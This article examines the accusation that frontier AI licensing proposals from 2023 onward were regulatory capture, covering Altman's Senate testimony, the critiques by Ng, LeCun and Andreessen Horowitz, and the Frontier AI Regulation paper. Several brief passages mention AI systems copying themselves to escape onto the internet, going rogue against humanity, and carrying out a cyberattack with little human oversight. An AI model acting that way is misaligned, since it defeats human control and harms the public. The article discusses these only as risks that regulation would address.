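# The regulatory capture accusation against frontier AI licensing and safety rules

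## What regulatory capture means and what was proposed in 2023

The regulatory capture accusation against frontier AI licensing is that leading AI companies asked governments for licences and safety rules because these would shut out smaller and open-source competitors. "Frontier AI" means highly capable general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the accusation in 2023 and 2024, and argued that AI safety advocates were helping the companies get the rules they wanted. "Frontier AI Regulation", a July 2023 white paper by Markus Anderljung and others, accepted part of this concern and argued that careful design of the rules could address it.

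Much of the dispute goes back to a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told senators that they should create an agency to license the most powerful AI models.

### Two directions of capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns public rules to its own benefit and against the public interest. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. In his model, incumbents, the companies already established in a market, welcome strict rules because the rules keep rivals out. This challenged the usual view that companies fight regulation.

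Licensing is the standard example. Suppose complying with a licence costs $20 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of it on compliance, while a startup with $10 million in revenue can't afford to enter the market. Economists call such a cost a barrier to entry. The incumbent also pays it, but can charge more because it has fewer competitors. It therefore gains from a strict rule and has no need to weaken it.

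In corrosive capture, by contrast, industry weakens, delays or prevents rules that would have protected the public. Someone who suspects it will look for companies lobbying against strict rules, rather than for them as in Stigler's model. A listener therefore cannot tell from the word "capture" alone whether the speaker fears too much regulation or too little. In their 2024 study *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues observe that most commentators on AI have Stigler's version in mind, although academics long ago widened the concept to include weak or missing rules.

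Wei and colleagues' own definition covers both directions: capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers produces a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. Neither a bad law that no company influenced nor a good law that companies lobbied for would qualify. Wei and colleagues stress that some industry participation is unavoidable and even desirable, because regulators need technical knowledge that companies hold. Besides lobbying, they count as influence donations, people moving between jobs in government and industry, control over the information that officials see, and the deference that comes with status. Companies can also influence policymakers indirectly, through academics, think tanks and the press.

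Both parts of the test are hard to apply to AI licensing. In the literature that Wei and colleagues draw on, catastrophic safety incidents and monopolistic markets both count as outcomes against the public interest. A licence for powerful AI models might make a catastrophe less likely but a monopoly more likely. Someone who thinks the models are dangerous and someone who doesn't can therefore disagree about whether the same licence, backed by the same lobbying, is capture. There was also no outcome to judge in May 2023, because Congress had passed no licensing law. Anyone who called the proposal capture was predicting what it would turn into.

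### What a licence for an AI model would be

A licence is permission that a developer must have before training or releasing a model. The law would set a threshold that excludes ordinary software and small models. A developer above the threshold would apply to an agency and show how the model had performed on safety tests, perhaps with a report from outside auditors. The agency could grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, and could later revoke it. Registration is a much lighter duty, because the developer only has to tell the government what it is doing before going ahead.

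A rule's threshold determines which developers bear its burden. The threshold can be based on compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. A law might cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, for example. Developers can work out this number before training, which makes the rule easy to apply, but it is a rough proxy for danger, and better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer calculations. The threshold can instead be based on what a model can do, such as helping someone design a new pathogen. This is closer to what people fear, but it requires reliable tests, and a developer may not know whether the rule covers a model until after paying to train it.

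Licensing raises a special difficulty for open-weight models. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called its parameters or "weights". Some developers publish the file, and anyone can then download, run and modify the model. Many people in this dispute call that "open source". Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, wrote that OpenAI did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models to anyone except its partner Microsoft. Customers instead sent requests to the company's servers and got answers.

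A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and switch the model off if an agency withdraws the licence. Once thousands of people have copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them. A condition such as "monitor how people use the model" would thus require little of OpenAI beyond what it already did, while a developer of open-weight models might have no way to comply, so open-source developers had reason to worry about licensing even if the licence were free.

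### What Altman asked for

The hearing took place before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. ChatGPT had been out for half a year, and several senators said that Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake. Altman had a friendly audience. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* that Altman had dined with dozens of lawmakers the evening before. According to a rush transcript of the hearing, *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Senator Dick Durbin could not remember large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

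Altman was fairly cautious in his written testimony, which is reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). He wrote that the government "should consider" "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Companies would test such models internally and externally before release and publish the results. Many kinds of experts and organisations could take part in writing and updating the safety standards. Altman also asked policymakers to consider global licensing, with some form of intergovernmental oversight.

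Altman went further when he spoke at the hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record, shows that his opening statement omitted the word "registration" and referred to "licensing and testing requirements". Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and that could take the licence away. The agency's safety standards would be based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. A model would have to pass before deployment, and auditors independent of both the company and the agency would check compliance.

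Senator Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such an agency. Altman replied, "I love my current job," and offered to send Kennedy recommendations of people who were qualified. The exchange was lighthearted and the offer probably innocent, but someone studying regulatory capture would take note of a company suggesting who should regulate it.

Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence from the commission that governs construction. Graham asked whether AI tools should need a licence too, and Altman answered, "Yes. We've been calling for this." Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for more powerful future systems and that the models of 2023 did not need it.

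### IBM's disagreement

Two of the three witnesses that day, Altman and Gary Marcus, proposed an agency that would license AI programs. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, favoured a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives to drugs. The third witness, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, did not propose a licensing agency, though some accounts give the impression that every witness wanted licences. The law firm Pillsbury, for example, wrote that "the witnesses proposed" an agency that would certify AI programs by licensing them.

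In written testimony, Montgomery urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI while "not regulating the technology itself". Montgomery argued that a wrench can assemble a desk or an airplane, and the law sets rules for the desk and the airplane. Regulating AI apart from its applications "would be a serious error", Montgomery wrote, according to the text in Digital Watch. IBM's position conflicted with OpenAI's because a licence for a general-purpose model regulates the technology, however it is later used.

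Montgomery made some concessions under questioning. When Graham asked whether there should be an agency to regulate the technology, Montgomery said, "I don't think so." When asked whether these tools should require a licence, Montgomery said "some of them, potentially, yes". Senator Cory Booker later asked whether Montgomery could imagine the need for a nimble agency that did monitoring. Montgomery answered "absolutely", but immediately went on to discuss requirements on "the uses of the technology". Hirono's summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee record is that "two of you said that we should have a licensing scheme".

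Established technology companies were therefore not united behind licensing. This is evidence against the claim that big business as a whole wanted the rules to capture regulation, but it is weaker evidence against the same accusation when aimed at OpenAI. Stigler's model concerns the companies that a barrier would protect, and in 2023 a barrier to building the most capable models would have protected the few companies already building them. IBM, which described itself to the senators as a supplier of AI to other businesses, had less to gain.

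### The worry about capture, in the same room

Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, raised the accusation at the hearing itself, where he doubted the whole idea of an agency. In the transcript by Hendrix, he says of government agencies that "they usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and that this had been the American experience for a hundred years. He proposed instead that people harmed by AI be able to sue the companies. Marcus objected that lawsuits can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, but agreed that litigation should remain one of the tools.

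When Senator Peter Welch, who supported an agency, asked what dangers might come with one, Marcus named "regulatory capture" as an obvious peril. He described both directions of capture together. The government might only appear to act, in a kind of greenwashing where "nothing really happens", and at the same time "we just keep out the little players" with burdens that only big ones can carry. Both can happen at once, because paperwork can be costly enough to stop a startup and still do nothing for safety. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, who was sympathetic to Altman throughout, warned soon afterwards that "rules can enable the big guys to get bigger". He added that the companies would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

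Altman had raised the point about small companies before Marcus did. He answered Welch's question first and named two dangers. One was slowing American industry so much that China or someone else moved ahead. The other was a regulatory burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Altman said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Earlier, when Senator Jon Ossoff asked what a law should cover, Altman had said that it should not stop the work of smaller companies, open-source developers and researchers. He said a compute threshold would be the easiest way to spare them, but he preferred a capability threshold as more accurate. He suggested that it might cover models able to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create novel biological agents.

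Altman said that small developers would still have to follow some rules despite the exemption, since "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model". Altman also expected only a few companies to be able to train the leading models, because of the resources required. When Booker asked whether that was dangerous, Altman saw both dangers and benefits, including that the authorities would have fewer companies to watch. A regulator might well make the same point, but a critic could take it as the head of a leading company explaining why it is convenient to have few competitors.

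Six days after the hearing, OpenAI published a statement that took the same position. As Pillsbury summarises it, an international authority should be able to inspect and audit AI systems above a certain capability threshold and restrict their deployment. OpenAI also said that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below the threshold without licences or audits, which it called burdensome. By 2025 Altman's emphasis had changed. Fortune (2025) contrasted the licensing proposal with his new testimony, in which he wanted regulation that "does not slow us down".

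On its face, the 2023 proposal was aimed at OpenAI itself and its largest rivals, and Altman said so repeatedly under oath. That makes it hard to describe as a plan to license every startup and hobbyist. But the exemption covers a small company only while its models stay below the threshold. A startup that wanted to compete with OpenAI at the frontier would have to cross it and would then need a licence. Altman also told Ossoff that a compute threshold might have to come down as algorithms became more efficient, in which case models that had been exempt would need a licence without having grown.

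## The accusation by Ng, LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz

Altman's promise to exempt small developers did not satisfy the critics. Three weeks after the Senate hearing, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that AI executives stood to profit from a government-backed cartel, and in October 2023 Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun made similar charges. All three thought licensing would entrench the largest companies, but Ng worried mainly about innovation, LeCun about a few companies controlling the information people see, and Andreessen about startups.

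### Ng and the case for regulating applications

Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, and taught Altman at Stanford. He told The Australian Financial Review, in an interview that Business Insider quoted, that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were creating fear of human extinction. He said lobbyists had used that fear as a weapon. He called licensing a "colossally dumb idea" that "would crush innovation", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

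Ng was more careful in his own newsletter, The Batch. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, from the same week, he wrote that many of the worried people were sincere. He added that others had a financial incentive to spread fear, since individuals could earn speaking fees, nonprofits could raise funds and legislators could attract campaign contributions. He described only "some lobbyists for large companies" as pressing for licences. A letter in the newsletter that November, *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), described pressure on open models that was unrelated to incumbents, from people in the US who wanted to slow the release of open software to keep it from the country's adversaries.

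Ng made the case most fully at a Senate forum on AI risk in December 2023. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* compares a large AI model to a powerful electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can go into a dangerous medical device or a bioweapons lab. Ng argued that it makes sense to regulate the devices and the weapons, but not the motors. He said rules for AI technology itself, such as licences or burdensome reporting, would let large companies "pull up the ladder" behind them.

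The comparison with motors works well for harms that a small model can cause about as easily as a large one, such as disinformation. It works less well for harms that only a highly capable model could help with, which were the main reason for proposing licences, because a bigger model may be able to do new kinds of things rather than just add power as a bigger motor does.

Ng did want regulation of applications, with stricter rules for products that reach more people. A chatbot with 100 million users would face more requirements than a research project with 100, and large platforms would have to give information to government agencies, academics and journalists. This addresses the problem of startups, because a company would face the heavier costs only once it had many users. But the number of users is a poor measure of some dangers. A single user could do great harm with a model that helps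 design a pathogen, and nobody can count the users of an open-weight model.

Ng also doubted that a compute threshold would keep exempting small companies. *Regulatory Capture*, by the blogger ajitjaokar, quotes his warning that "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch". As computing gets cheaper, companies without big tech's compliance staff could reach a threshold that once covered only the largest ones, even if the government never lowered it.

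Much of this depends on the danger being small. In his Senate statement, Ng illustrated how someone might estimate it by multiplying three guesses: a 0.1% chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1% chance that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and a 1% chance that it gains the means to do so. He got one in 10 million over a century, but admitted that the assumptions were debatable. The guess about other systems looks the weakest. If companies train their leading systems in similar ways, whatever made one go rogue could affect the others too, and the chance that they fail to stop it would be far above 1%.

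### LeCun and the control of information

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023. He had shared the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who were by then warning that AI might threaten human survival. LeCun told the Financial Times that companies calling for regulation wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". He attributed their demands to a "superiority complex", the belief that nobody else could develop AI safely. He compared regulating leading models in 2023 to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them. He thought the debate about existential risk was premature until someone could design a system that learned as well as a cat.

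LeCun's claim that the models of the time could not plan or really reason is now dated, since later models can do much more of both, but his main argument was about power.

He made that argument on 29 October 2023, in a post on X to a fellow academic who had warned of catastrophe. In the post, which the forum thread *Regulate Us!* reproduces, LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He accused the worried scientists only of giving "ammunition" to the lobbyists. If the scientists' campaign succeeded, he warned, the result would be a catastrophe by anyone's standards, in which "a small number of companies will control AI".

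LeCun expected AI assistants to replace search engines and become the store of all human knowledge and culture. Whoever ran them could control "people's entire digital diet". He feared for democracy and cultural diversity if regulation ended open-source AI, because that power would go to a few companies on the US West Coast and in China. An open platform could instead draw on contributions from everyone, as Wikipedia does.

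Someone who accepts this argument can grant that open models carry some risk and still hold that concentrated control is worse. But LeCun overreached in calling the outcome inevitable. A licensing rule that covered only a few frontier models would leave many open models legal, and people could keep adapting those to their own languages and cultures. The outcome he feared would happen only if the rules covered most open models, or if the exempt models were so much worse that hardly anyone used them.

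Like Ng, LeCun accepted some regulation. He wanted governments to regulate products but not research and development. CFA Institute (2026) quoted him as favouring rules wherever deployed AI "may have a big impact on people's rights". It isn't obvious how this distinction applies to open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's weights makes it available to everyone, but may never deploy a product. The duties would then presumably fall on whoever built a product with the model, which would suit Meta. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) conceded to the Senate intelligence committee that not every model "can or should be open sourced", but gave no test for deciding which ones should be.

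### Andreessen Horowitz, Baptists and bootleggers

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023), a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, explained how sincere people end up helping incumbents. He used the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of such alliances, which Yandle called "Baptists and bootleggers", and illustrated it with the American prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they believed that drinking was destroying society. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, made a fortune because the ban removed their legal competitors.

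In the AI version, the Baptists are people who believe in existential risk. "Strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it," Andreessen wrote. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved AI vendors from startups and open source.

The two groups don't need to coordinate. A company that openly asks for protection from competitors sounds selfish, and a politician would struggle to defend granting it. The campaigners supply a reason the politician can repeat in public. The company, which has lawyers and a lot of money at stake, can then work on the details of the rule. Ng had the same mechanism in mind when he wrote that exaggerated risks give legislators "cover", as did LeCun when he made his remark about ammunition.

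Andreessen thought that the bootleggers win "even when the Baptists are right". His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers had wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks later became much larger. Their growth fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the law caused it or that the banks had asked for the law. One case also can't establish that bootleggers usually win.

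Andreessen also blurred his own distinction between sincere and self-interested advocates. He wrote that it wasn't enough to "impugn their motives" and that their arguments deserved an answer on the merits. Yet he also wrote that anyone who takes a salary or grants to foster "AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger", and he compared believers in AI risk to an apocalypse cult. By that standard, hardly any professional risk researcher could count as sincere, nor could an investor who profits from AI companies.

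On the risks themselves, Andreessen argued that AI isn't alive, so it has no goals and won't decide to kill anyone. He accepted that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, but proposed countering this with existing criminal law and AI-based defences.

The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* describes his plan as letting large and small companies alike build AI aggressively without government interference, while the large ones were not "allowed to achieve regulatory capture" through incorrect claims of risk. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who spoke at the same Senate forum as Ng, predicted in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) that "incumbent behemoths" would exploit any framework that grew out of calls for licensing. He also told senators that open code was safer because so many people inspect it, and that the industry had "now solved" the problem of explaining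 how models reach their conclusions. The second claim was wrong, because although access to a model's weights helps researchers study it, they still can't reliably tell from those billions of numbers why it gave a particular answer.

In 2024 the firm, which calls itself a16z, extended the complaint beyond AI with its "Little Tech Agenda". It wrote in its summary that harmful government policies "now pose the greatest threat to startups".

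### The argument step by step

The shared accusation has five steps:

1. Companies and safety advocates exaggerate the risk of catastrophe from AI.
2. Licences and safety rules carry fixed costs, which a developer must pay whatever its size.
3. Incumbents can bear these costs more easily than startups and open-source developers.
4. Incumbents are asking for the rules.
5. Therefore, incumbents are asking for the rules in order to exclude rivals.

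Ng's case against licensing rests on the claims that the risk is exaggerated and the costs are unequal (steps 1 to 3). The claim about risk matters most, because slower innovation might be worth accepting to avoid a large danger. His case doesn't depend on the claim about motives, and a year later he gave that claim less importance. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he still wrote that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors. But he added that the motivations behind any specific person's actions are "hard to guess", and that he preferred to argue about what a policy would do.

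LeCun stated the motive as a fact and named three people. His warning about concentrated power would hold without it, since a few companies could end up in control whatever they intended. The warning depends on the rules driving out open models almost entirely, not just raising costs, and on open models being less dangerous than concentrated control. That last claim is more modest than his view that the doomsday scenarios are "preposterous".

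Andreessen's theory of bootleggers can hold even if the risk is real. It depends on the claims about costs and about who is asking for regulation (steps 2 to 4), plus the assumption that self-interested companies usually get their way. But if AI could cause a catastrophe, the threat of capture would be a reason to write a better rule or to keep companies away from the drafting. It would not support his conclusion that governments should leave AI development alone.

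Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, made a similar argument without claiming to know that the risk was small. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) wrote that "we don't know what might turn out to be possible" and that strict licensing would still concentrate power in unsustainable ways. Evidence that AI is dangerous does not refute this argument, because who controls the technology matters more as it becomes more powerful.

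The conclusion about motives (step 5) does not follow from the other steps. A company can profit from a rule but want it for another reason. Its executives may believe in the danger, even if they are wrong. They may also want to reassure customers, or to get a mild rule in place before a disaster leads to a harsh one.

Motives can also be mixed. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said that sharing very powerful AI openly was a bad idea. Fortune (2023) also quotes him on OpenAI's secrecy about its own models, for which he called safety "not yet as salient a reason" as competition. This is unusually direct evidence of a commercial motive for the secrecy, but it doesn't show why Altman asked for licences. Better evidence of a commercial motive for seeking regulation would be a company lobbying for provisions that burden rivals without making anyone safer, or against exemptions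 for small developers. Support for rules that were expensive for the company itself would be evidence against such a motive.

Wei and colleagues define capture by its outcome, so the accusation can be true even if nobody had a bad motive. Whether it is true depends more on the size of the risk than on what Altman or Hassabis privately wanted.

### Hassabis's reply and the accusers' own interests

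Hassabis answered LeCun two days after the post, in an interview with CNBC. "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann," he said, according to *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, a CNBC report reprinted by NBC Chicago. Hassabis denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and named three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term problem of controlling very capable AI. He wanted to start the conversation early rather than "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

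Hassabis argued that the risk was real and defended his company's motives, but he did not address how regulation would affect small developers. He also described misuse as a question of "proliferation" and access to AI systems, and a government that wanted to limit access would probably have to restrict open models. LeCun could have believed everything Hassabis said about DeepMind's intentions and still expected a few companies to end up in control.

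The accusers had interests too. Meta was releasing its Llama models openly, and The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* suggested that Meta might want them to become a kind of operating system for AI applications, like Android for phones. Meta could then earn money from additional services. The article also argued that LeCun's views were probably his own, because he could choose his employer and may have started Meta's open-source strategy.

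LeCun's later career supports that reading. He left Meta and, as Oreskovic (2026) reported, raised $1 billion to pursue a different technology. He kept attacking what French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* calls the industry's "safety priesthood", but he now has a new stake as a competitor of the companies that sell large language models.

TIME reported that Andreessen Horowitz invested in 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 in 2023. Strict licensing could have kept some of them out of the market. Ng leads AI Fund, whose investments include the education company Kira Learning. He prefers rules for AI applications, which would cover many such companies, so self-interest explains his position less well than it explains Andreessen Horowitz's.

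None of these stakes makes an argument wrong. If compliance costs keep startups out of a market, that is true even when a startup investor points it out. A stake matters more when readers have to take someone's word for a fact. LeCun wrote that very few of his academic colleagues believed in the doomsday scenarios, and Ng reported that most of the biologists he had consulted thought a bioweapon would be hard to make even with AI. A survey or an experiment would be better evidence for either claim. Likewise, OpenAI, one of the companies they accused, might gain from a licence, but this doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

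### The charge against Anthropic in 2025

LeCun renewed the accusation in November 2025. Anthropic had reported a large cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy had called for tougher regulation in response. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun said that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to stoke fear and win rules that would disadvantage open models.

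The argument was the same as in 2023, but people could now check more of it, because the earlier dispute was largely about what future systems might do and this one was about whether an attack had happened as Anthropic described. Even if Anthropic was right about the attack, it was weak evidence for restricting open models in particular, because the attackers had used Claude, Anthropic's own closed model. That also makes the report an odd choice for a company trying to make only its rivals look dangerous. However, Anthropic could detect the attackers and ban their accounts, which the developer of an open-weight model could not have done.

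## The defence by the authors of Frontier AI Regulation

The fullest answer to Ng and LeCun is *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which was published three months before they made their accusations. The paper argued that governments would need to oversee the most capable AI models, possibly by licensing them, and listed regulatory capture and concentration of power among the dangers of its own proposal.

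The white paper's 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, companies and a law firm. The first author, Markus Anderljung, is head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit in Oxford. Four authors listed OpenAI among their affiliations, two listed Google DeepMind and one listed Microsoft. Another worked on the paper while a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. According to a note under the names, authorship did not imply endorsement of every claim, or endorsement by the author's organisation.

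Howard, who reviewed the paper before its release, drew attention to these ties. Companies that a licence would cover helped to design it through their staff, though this doesn't show that they steered the argument. The authors themselves warned that rules based on private-sector expertise could be "biased towards pro-industry positions". They were also open to criticism, and one of them, Yonadav Shavit, helped Howard strengthen his attack on the paper.

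### Why regulate models as well as their uses

Ng wanted governments to regulate applications and leave the underlying models alone. Anderljung and colleagues thought that this would sometimes be too late, for three reasons:

- Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and people may discover a dangerous ability only after its release.
- Users find ways around the safeguards that developers build in.
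- Models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted the weights online against Meta's terms.

A rule that applies only once someone builds a product would do nothing about a model that thieves had already copied.

*Frontier AI Regulation* proposed a regime with three building blocks. The first was a process for writing safety standards, involving at least AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, other academics and consumer representatives. The second was visibility for regulators, through disclosure duties, audits and whistleblower protection. The third was enforcement, which could range from voluntary certification to fines by a supervisory authority to licences.

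At a minimum, the standards would require developers to assess each model's risks, let outside experts test the model, base the release decision on the results, and keep monitoring the model afterwards. If the assessment found severe risks very unlikely, even after later improvements to the model, the developer would face no further restrictions under these rules and could publish the weights. If it found severe risks that nobody could confidently reduce, the developer should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it.

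Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm, and only where other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. A licence to deploy a model would work much like approval for a new drug. They also considered a licence to develop one, which might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training began. As a precedent, they cited the special certificate that the United States requires before anyone can test an experimental aircraft.

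Carpenter and Ezell, who study drug regulation, criticised the comparison with drugs in *An FDA for AI?*, arguing that drug-style approval rules would fit frontier AI badly if governments applied them simplistically.

Anderljung wanted more than the paper recommended. In a July 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he favoured requiring a licence to be a frontier developer and a licence to deploy each frontier model, and probably a licence to train one as well. He added that some of his co-authors were less certain.

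### The answer to the charge of capture

The paper separates two problems that the accusers often treated as one. The first is that licensing "could have the effect of centralizing power" in the companies that hold licences, even if the regulator were honest and expert. The second is that a regulator without enough expertise would depend on the companies it regulates and would come to share their views.

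The authors' first safeguard against concentration was a narrow scope that clearly exempted models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous. They also suggested subsidies to help smaller organisations comply, powers to stop companies from abusing a dominant position, and public support for wide access to low-risk AI.

*Frontier AI Regulation* calls for governments to limit their dependence on industry by hiring their own AI experts, and by consulting academics and civil society in detail before implementing any of the proposals. A footnote adds further policies to consider, such as drawing on independent expertise, reassessing rules regularly, rotating staff between roles and making officials wait before they take jobs in the industry.

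These are sensible remedies, but the paper barely develops them. It doesn't specify the size of the subsidies or choose an agency. More importantly, a legislature could adopt the licence without the remedies, since subsidies need a budget and new competition powers might need a separate law. Andreessen's theory of bootleggers predicts that companies would fight hardest over these details. To answer him, the paper would have had to explain how to ensure that the remedies were adopted along with the licence.

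The shortage of expertise was already visible in 2023. The journalist Ezra Klein told 80,000 Hours that there was "a weird level of reliance by the policymakers" on the people building AI systems. He wanted the government to pay high salaries and build up places with perhaps 300 excellent AI experts.

Later work by some of the same authors shows how hard this reliance is to escape. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommended that regulators begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make systems safe, and write more specific rules over time. It assumed that regulators knew too little to write detailed rules and that companies were best placed to invent safety practices, even though companies' incentives differed from the public interest. Close oversight was supposed to make up for this. Without it, companies would largely decide what the principles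 meant. The paper also assumed that frontier developers could handle the uncertainty of vague rules, which is more plausible for Google than for a new competitor.

Anderljung and Korinek (2024) restated the case in a January article for the website Lawfare that shares the white paper's main title, *Frontier AI Regulation*. By then President Biden had ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anderljung and Korinek objected that the government might learn of a dangerous model and have no clear power to stop it. For the riskiest systems, they suggested requiring a company to show a regulator that its model was safe enough, rather than requiring the regulator to prove it unsafe.

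They expected the rules to affect only a handful of rich companies. Even so, they conceded that the market for the most advanced systems "may become more concentrated", and again proposed subsidies and antitrust enforcement. Their example of a subsidy was a National AI Research Resource, a public programme to give researchers computing power and data. That would help universities more than it would help a startup that wanted to sell a competing model.

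### Why a company might ask for rules

Anderljung explained the companies' behaviour by arguing that regulation can "put a floor on safe behaviour". If a developer wants to spend six months testing a model but expects a rival to release one without testing, a rule that makes both test removes the rival's advantage. Anderljung also believed that some leaders of AI companies sincerely thought the technology was dangerous, though he based this mostly on his impression of the people he talked to.

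The same rule can set a minimum safety standard and make it harder for new companies to enter the market. Such a rule raises rivals' costs, and a company may welcome both effects. It serves as a safety standard, rather than only a barrier to entry, if the tests it requires make people safer.

In what he called a cynical take, he also suggested that companies usually "fight tooth and nail" against regulation until they think it is going to happen. They then announce their support, which may give them more influence over the details. This differs from Stigler's model, in which incumbents want the rules from the start. If the cynical account is right, companies' support should fade when regulation becomes less likely.

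Later in the interview Anderljung called worries about capture "a bit overblown". He accepted that regulation often creates barriers that established companies profit from, as drug companies do. But he thought the important question was whether industry could distort a rule so much that society would be better off without it, and he doubted this happened often. When it did, he argued, people could notice and respond. He gave the example of American boards that set electricity prices, some of which filled with people from the industry until governments reformed or dissolved them.

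Anderljung's test is close to Wei and colleagues' definition, which also requires harm to the public interest. His reassurance is weaker than his test, because he admitted that he didn't know the history of the boards very well, and because customers can see an electricity price more easily than a lenient safety assessment. He suggested ways to make capture harder, such as spreading enforcement across many existing regulators and letting people sue developers for harm. He argued that courts are harder to capture than one agency, but he didn't think lawsuits would be enough alone. Weighing the risk of locking in bad standards too early, he said he might prefer a licensing regime to start in a year rather than immediately.

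### What a licence would cost, and to whom

An invented example helps test the claim that a narrow scope protects small developers. Suppose that complying with a licence costs $10 million per model, regardless of size, and that training runs costing less than $100 million are exempt. A company then pays an extra 1% on a $1 billion run, an extra 10% on a $100 million run, and nothing extra on a run below the threshold.

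The critics are right that the challenger at the frontier bears ten times the relative burden of its larger rival. The threshold might also lead a developer to stay small, because a run costing slightly more than $100 million would require another $10 million for the licence. But the defenders are right that most startups, academics and hobbyists never come near the threshold. Even for the challenger, the training run is the larger barrier, costing ten times as much as the licence. A $9 million subsidy would cut the challenger's burden to 1%, the same as the larger company's.

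However, compliance costs are only part of the burden. An agency may take months to decide, and it may refuse. A large company can keep selling its older models while it waits, but a startup with one model may run out of cash. A compliance subsidy does not solve this, and it does not help an open-weight developer if the licence requires monitoring that becomes impossible after the model is released.

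Klein warned that Congress might balk at "an almost government-protected monopoly". He was thinking of Google, Meta and Microsoft, which had the lawyers and lobbyists to get through a long approval process easily. A licence open to everyone who meets the standard does not create a monopoly, but it can have a similar effect if few companies besides the largest can afford to apply. Klein himself had gone back and forth on licensing. He thought it made sense to confine AI development to highly regulated facilities if AI was like a powerful weapon, but the same policy looked unreasonable to him if AI was a consumer product.

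### How a compute threshold ages

"Frontier AI Regulation" gives 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold. At 2023 prices, the computing alone for a model at that threshold would have cost about $100 million or more. The authors reasoned that anyone who crossed such a threshold could probably afford to comply.

That may not stay true. According to Anderljung and Korinek, no developer had trained a model with 10^26 operations as of January 2024. But they cited an estimate that the computing power used for notable models was growing 4.2-fold each year. At that rate, a developer using a tenth of the threshold would reach it in about 19 months.

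As hardware gets cheaper, the rule applies to smaller companies, which was Ng's point about the supercomputer and the pocket watch. In the invented example, if the price of the training run fell from $100 million to $20 million, the $10 million compliance cost would rise from 10% of the run's price to 50%.

As algorithms improve, a model with the same dangerous ability can fall below the threshold. A government could lower the threshold to catch these more efficient models, but it couldn't also raise it to spare smaller companies.

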